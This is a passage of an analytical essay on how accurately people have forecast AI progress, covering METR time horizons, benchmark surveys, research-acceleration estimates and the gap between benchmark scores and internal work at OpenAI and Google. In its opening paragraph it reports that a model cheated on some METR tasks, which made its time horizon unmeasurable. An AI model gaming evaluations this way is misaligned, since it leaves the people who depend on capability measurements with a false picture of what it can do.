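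It may never be clear how accurate Cotra's January forecast was. Metavert reports that METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Cotra's forecast would look too high under the first rule, too low under the second, and far too low under the third.

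### Forecasting the speed of research

The AI Futures Project also has a mathematical model of how AI will speed up AI research. Each of the group's forecasters supplies their own assumptions, so the results depend partly on judgment. The group improved the model in August 2026 and reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its members felt "somewhat more confident" as a result.

On 5 November, METR published an investigation of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be. The figures are consistent if the factors multiply, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. Even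 with the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in the August model.

Events given a 4% chance do sometimes happen, and it is not certain that this one did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the true figure were 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.3.

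Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz argues that even the higher estimate should not have surprised anyone, because Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. The criticism is partly fair, but the August model came out before that report.

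The size of the revision is more worrying. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and the others expected it later. In November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Many factors contributed, but Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the most important. Forecasts that move by more than a year within three months, mainly because of one uncertain estimate, can't have had much solid evidence behind them. The new forecasts will be easy to score, since most of 2027 is still to come.

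### The record in 2021 and 2022

Forecasters also tended to underestimate progress at the start of the decade. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores in June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For MMLU, their median forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. For MATH, their median forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. They had not expected models to reach 50% on MATH until about 2025.

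The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test), while experts had given 21% to 44%.

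### All the forecasts together

The table covers the main forecasts, starting with those made by formula. A dash in the range column means the table lists only a central figure.

| Method | Date made | Target | Forecast | Range | Result | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula: Pimpale and colleagues | Feb 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, best agents, Jan 2026 | 87% | – | 80.9% | Too high |
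| Same | Feb 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, simple agents, Jan 2026 | 54% | – | No matching score | Probably too low |
| Same | Feb 2025 | Cybench, best agents, Jan 2026 | 66% | – | 82% | Too low |
| Same | Feb 2025 | Cybench, simple agents, Jan 2026 | 55% | – | No matching score | Unknown |
| Same | Feb 2025 | RE-Bench, Jan 2026 | 0.73 | – | 1.13 on five of seven problems | Too low |
| Same | Feb 2025 | Date of a score of 1 on RE-Bench | Dec 2026 | Aug 2025 to May 2033 (95%) | By the end of 2025 | Too late |
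| Formula with judged inputs: AI Futures model | Aug 2026 | AI-driven research speed-up of at least 1.7 times by Nov 2026 | Under 4% | – | About 1.7 times, inferred from METR | Too low, if the estimate is right |
| Judgment: Steinhardt's forecasters | 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% | Too low |
| Same | 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | – | 67.5% | Too low |
| Judgment: Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to Oct 2022 | MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, mid-2025 | 7% to 44% chance of the actual results | – | Happened | Too low |
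| Judgment: survey of AI researchers | Dec 2024 | Year AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | 2054 | – | Apparently 2026 | Too late |
| Judgment: AI 2025 survey | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | – | 80.9% | Too high |
| Same | Same | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | – | 82% | Too low |
| Same | Same | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 on five of seven problems | Very close |
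| Same | Same | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | – | 72.6% | Too low |
| Same | Same | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | – | 40.7% | Very close |
| Judgment: Greenblatt | Early 2025 | 50% time horizon, Aug 2025 | 8 hours thought plausible | – | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too high |
| Judgment: *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | – | 74.5% | Too high |
| Same | Apr 2025 | Overall pace of progress | 100% | – | About 65%, later about 75% | Too fast |
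| Judgment: Greenblatt | Aug 2025 | 50% time horizon, Nov 2026 | About 15 hours, from 170-day doublings | – | About a working week, new tasks | Probably too low |
| Judgment: Todd | From Aug 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | – | 94% by September | Too low |
| Judgment: LEAP experts | Nov to Dec 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | – | At least 33% | Too low |
| Judgment: most of the LEAP panel | Before Apr 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | – | About 3.1 hours by spring | Too low |
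| Judgment: Cotra | Jan 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) | About a working week in Nov, new tasks | Probably too low |
| Same | Mar 2026 | Same | Over 100 hours | – | Not settled | Unknown |

The two dozen rows may amount to only four or five independent tests of forecasting, because many of the forecasts were wrong for the same reason. Three forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and all three missed the same slow stretch. Most of the forecasts for 2026 were too low because progress sped up.

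### Did errors shrink?

Errors in percentage points are hard to compare when some scores are near the middle of the scale and others near its ends, so the odds used in the sigmoid are a fairer measure. In 2021, the forecast odds of a correct answer were too low by a factor of 7 on MATH and 1.6 on MMLU. In the AI 2025 survey, which looked about as far ahead, the largest error on the four benchmarks scored in percentages was a factor of 2.8, on Cybench, and the other three were below 1.8. On this comparison alone, forecasters seem to have improved.

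The forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. Within weeks, the experts' odds on LiveCodeBench Pro had proved too low by a factor of at least 3, and Todd's odds on FrontierMath were too low by a factor of 33 with three months still to go. The 2025 survey may have done well mainly because progress that year was closer to what its respondents expected. Epoch AI suggests that they were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else, and such a group will look skilful whenever progress is fast.

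No benchmark allows a direct comparison, because MATH and MMLU had become too easy to be worth forecasting by 2025. The forecasters also changed, since those in 2021 were hired professionals and those in the later survey were volunteers who follow AI closely. A smaller error could therefore be due to better forecasting, an easier benchmark or a different kind of forecaster, and there isn't enough data to distinguish these explanations.

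### Did the ranges hold the results?

Very few of these forecasts included a range that can be scored now. Pimpale and colleagues' interval for when AI would reach human-level performance on RE-Bench contained the actual date, but the interval was nearly eight years wide and the date fell in its first five months. Their 95% interval for the first 90% score on SWE-bench Verified runs from October 2025 to September 2027. That is narrow enough to test the forecast, but no model had scored 90% by the end of 2025. The outcome of Cotra's January forecast falls near the edge of its range.

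The clearest failures are forecasts that confidently gave fast progress a low probability. The AI Futures model's 4%, Todd's 7% on a major mathematics problem and the superforecasters' 7% to 20% on the 2025 benchmarks were all for outcomes that have since happened or appear to have happened. This sample is biased, because people look back at forecasts more often when they fail. But well-calibrated forecasters would rarely miss so often in the same direction. The upper ends of the forecast ranges were probably too low, even where the central forecast was sensible.

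### Formulas against judgment

The formula from Pimpale and colleagues and the AI 2025 survey are best compared on the three benchmarks that both covered. The formula was closer by 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and by 4 points on Cybench. The survey was closer on RE-Bench, with an error of 0.03 against 0.40, though the formula's RE-Bench forecast was for agents with little elicitation. The formula also used at least one more month of information than the survey. These mixed results on three questions give no reason to prefer either method.

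Both methods gave forecasts that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. This is not very surprising, because the human forecasters were often extrapolating too. Cotra started from METR's trend and raised it, and Todd chose a midpoint between two trends. They needed judgment mostly to decide which trend to follow and how far to trust it, and a researcher using a formula makes the same choice when selecting the data.

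Anyone can rerun a formula on new data and see where it went wrong, whereas few survey respondents explain how they reached a figure. But researchers have mostly used formulas for backtests. There will be too few cases to judge whether formulas or human panels do better until more researchers publish dated forecasts, with ranges, for the same benchmarks the panels are forecasting. Surveys are closer to providing a usable record. LEAP surveys its panel every month, and AI Digest's survey has a 2026 edition, which will allow the first comparison between two consecutive years of forecasts from the same organiser.

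## Do forecast scores stand for real-world ability?

People usually want to know whether AI can do a programmer's job or run a research project, and a forecast can be wrong about that even if it predicts a benchmark score correctly. One reason is that benchmark designers prefer tasks that software can check, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers.

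### Messier tasks and slower humans

METR's 2025 paper listed five ways in which its tasks were easier than real work. Software scored all of them, which left little room for value judgments. None involved other agents, few limited the resources available, and few had serious consequences for a single mistake. The environment usually stayed the same unless the AI changed it. Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and rated every task that takes people at least a minute on them. On the messier half of these tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critical article in Transformer, argues that this should have been the paper's main result.

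The 30% figure describes models from early 2025, when the longest horizon was under an hour, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. It also doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, since messier tasks may be longer. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends over time in the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, which matters more to a forecaster than the 30% figure.

Witkin's objection to the human times is harder to dismiss. METR's engineers fixed problems in their codebase 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders METR hired and timed on the same work. A task that takes an outsider five hours might therefore take one hour for the employee the AI would replace. METR also paid the outsiders by the hour, although it offered bonuses for speed.

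Defenders of the graph usually reply that such errors change the level of the horizons but not how fast they grow. Witkin answers that the size of the errors may vary by task. Suppose an expert takes as long as an outsider on a 5-minute task but only a fifth as long on a 5-hour one. Progress from the first task to the second would then be a sixtyfold increase in outsider time but only a twelvefold increase in expert time, and a seven-month doubling time would become about eleven and a half months. ErnestScribbler's check of the doubling time could not rule this out.

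But some evidence in the same article suggests that METR may understate growth. In a small sample of recordings of 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If METR excluded that time, the short tasks would count as shorter and growth would look faster. Nobody knows which bias is larger. One reader replied to Witkin that METR had since looked at other domains, and that critics who expected exponential growth only in software were probably wrong.

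### Code that passes and code that people accept

SWE-bench counts a code change as correct if it passes the project's tests. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written changes that pass. Maintainers also have to read the code, keep it consistent with the rest of the project and fix it later, and tests check little of this. If maintainers rejected a quarter of passing changes, for example, the best score at the end of 2025, 81%, would correspond to about 61% of tasks solved acceptably. A correct forecast of that score would have overstated the ability the benchmark is meant to measure by about 20 points.

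METR tested judgment more directly in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues updated its measurements. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are not fully consistent, but the models were evidently weak at the task and improving.

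That improvement is hard to compare with a time horizon, because a change in verbal grade has no doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The judgment tests are therefore good evidence that coding results overstate general research ability, but they show almost nothing about whether the gap is growing.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

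AI companies can measure performance on work that their staff actually needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often agents completed tasks that researchers had given them, without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
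| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI abilities are uneven, a pattern called the "jagged frontier". Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over differences this large.

The results also depend on whether needing human help counts as failure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported from the same announcement that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at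 least one human intervention. Someone who had forecast that AI would handle multi-day research tasks by September could claim success only if the forecast allowed for supervision. As a forecast of unsupervised work, it would have been far too optimistic.

Google's internal evidence is similarly mixed. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that some components were becoming automated, with humans still involved. Ramez Naam combined data on internal tasks from Google's Gemini 4 model card with data from OpenAI to make the most direct comparison so far between benchmark horizons and real work.

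### Where 33 and 41 come from

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates this ratio for each company:

ratio = 80% horizon inferred from benchmarks / 80% horizon on internal tasks

The denominator in Naam's published ratios is the length of internal task that agents complete 80% of the time. The ratios imply that this length is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

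OpenAI's October figures lead to a similar estimate. If tasks typically take 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the success rates of 46% and 35% (odds of 0.85 and 0.54) imply that doubling the length cuts the odds of success by 37%. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, the success rate reaches 80%, or odds of four to one, at about 16 minutes.

For the numerator, Naam uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, to estimate its 80% horizon on METR's tasks. Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI's model and 41 for Google's, with denominators of 12 and 9 minutes, imply estimates of roughly 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

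Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which use an estimated 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on 1 September. These compare one company's model with another company's internal work, so they are much less informative than the ratios of 33 and 41, which at least use matched models.

### Objections to the ratio

One weakness of this ratio is that its numerator is a horizon inferred from a capability score, and a small error in the score can double or halve it. The gap would probably still be large with a measured horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview, an older model. Dividing that by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of about 15, and the bottom of METR's range gives 8.

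The denominator is less certain. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 38% instead of 35%, the rough calculation above would give an 80% horizon of 6 or 7 minutes, and at 32% it would give 28 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.4 hours either way, because it lies much closer to the data. Comparing 50% horizons would therefore have been more reliable, though the result would have been less striking.

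Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason for caution about short horizons. If OpenAI's tasks have one too, the 33-fold difference in minutes may not reflect a huge difference in ability, because a slight improvement could move the internal horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and reduce the ratio to 13.

Some tasks were also impossible for any agent, perhaps because the request was unclear or the idea behind an experiment was wrong. Naam lists this among the criticisms the article received. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Counting only the possible tasks, October's success rates would then be 57.5% and 44%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes. The 79% success rate on monitoring training runs is consistent with such a ceiling, but ordinary mistakes could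 equally explain it.

The two figures in the ratio may also be based on people with different knowledge of the code. METR timed people who had never seen it. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their projects well, work that takes them 12 minutes might take an outsider one to three and a half hours, judging by METR's comparison of outsiders with its own engineers. That would shrink the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. The comparison covers only a few problems in one codebase, so it can't provide a precise correction, but the difference in familiarity could explain more of the gap than any of the other objections.

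Companies also differ, and Anthropic may be ahead. In a comment on METR's study of Anthropic, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the growth rate of OpenAI's scores on the capability index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's models have since improved faster than OpenAI's. This weakens the ratios of 133 and 177, but not the matched ones.

Anthropic has published no figure that would allow the same calculation, and METR's study of the company is too heavily redacted to provide one. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

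### A constant gap or a widening one

If real-world horizons were always one thirty-third as long as benchmark horizons, they would lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Forecasts of growth would still be right, and adding the lag would correct the dates. But if the gap is widening, no fixed correction works, and the error grows with the length of the forecast.

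Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. As a rough check, the table applies the method used above to OpenAI's figures for March and October, first including all tasks and then assuming that a fifth of them were impossible.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
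| 50%, all tasks | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80%, all tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, if a fifth were impossible | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 4 months |
| 80%, if a fifth were impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Compared with that rate, OpenAI's data, taken at face value, support a gap that widens slightly at 50% success and dramatically at 80%. But if some tasks were impossible, most of the widening at 80% disappears, and the two growth rates at 50% become nearly equal. Impossible tasks could distort the growth rate as well as the level, so the 80% figures are weak evidence that real progress has nearly stalled.

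OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which adds more uncertainty. If researchers got better at picking suitable tasks, agents improved less than the table suggests and the gap widened faster. If they assigned harder tasks of the same length, agents improved more than the table suggests and the gap widened more slowly. Google's single figure gives no growth rate.

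The data clearly support a gap in level between benchmark performance and real work. They suggest the gap is widening slowly, but are too weak to rule out a constant one. A forecaster should not treat METR's horizon as the length of job that an AI can do unattended, and should allow for slower growth in real work than on the benchmark. The evidence does not yet justify replacing METR's growth rate with the 19-month figure.

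### A test on the same work each time

Testing every new model on the same sample of real work, under the same rules, would settle much of this question. Several companies could each draw a random sample of tasks their staff had already finished, save the code and data as they were when each task began, and record how long the work took. Using finished tasks would exclude most impossible ones, but also the failed projects that make research hard. The companies would have to keep the tasks private and out of training data. The people who normally approve such work would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. The companies would also need to report success with and without human help.

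Forecasters would publish their predictions before each round. One forecast could assume a constant gap, with real-world horizons doubling every 3.6 months, and another could use the five-month doubling time from OpenAI's data. Starting from October's figures, the two forecasts for the four-to-eight-hour tasks would be 57% and 51% after seven months. With 300 tasks, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a round at that point would barely distinguish the forecasts. After fourteen months they would be 76% and 66%, far enough apart for a sample of the same size to distinguish them.

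According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has renewed a proposal for laboratories to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development, but it gave no date for its own next update. Regular dates would matter because a company that chooses when to publish can wait for a good result.
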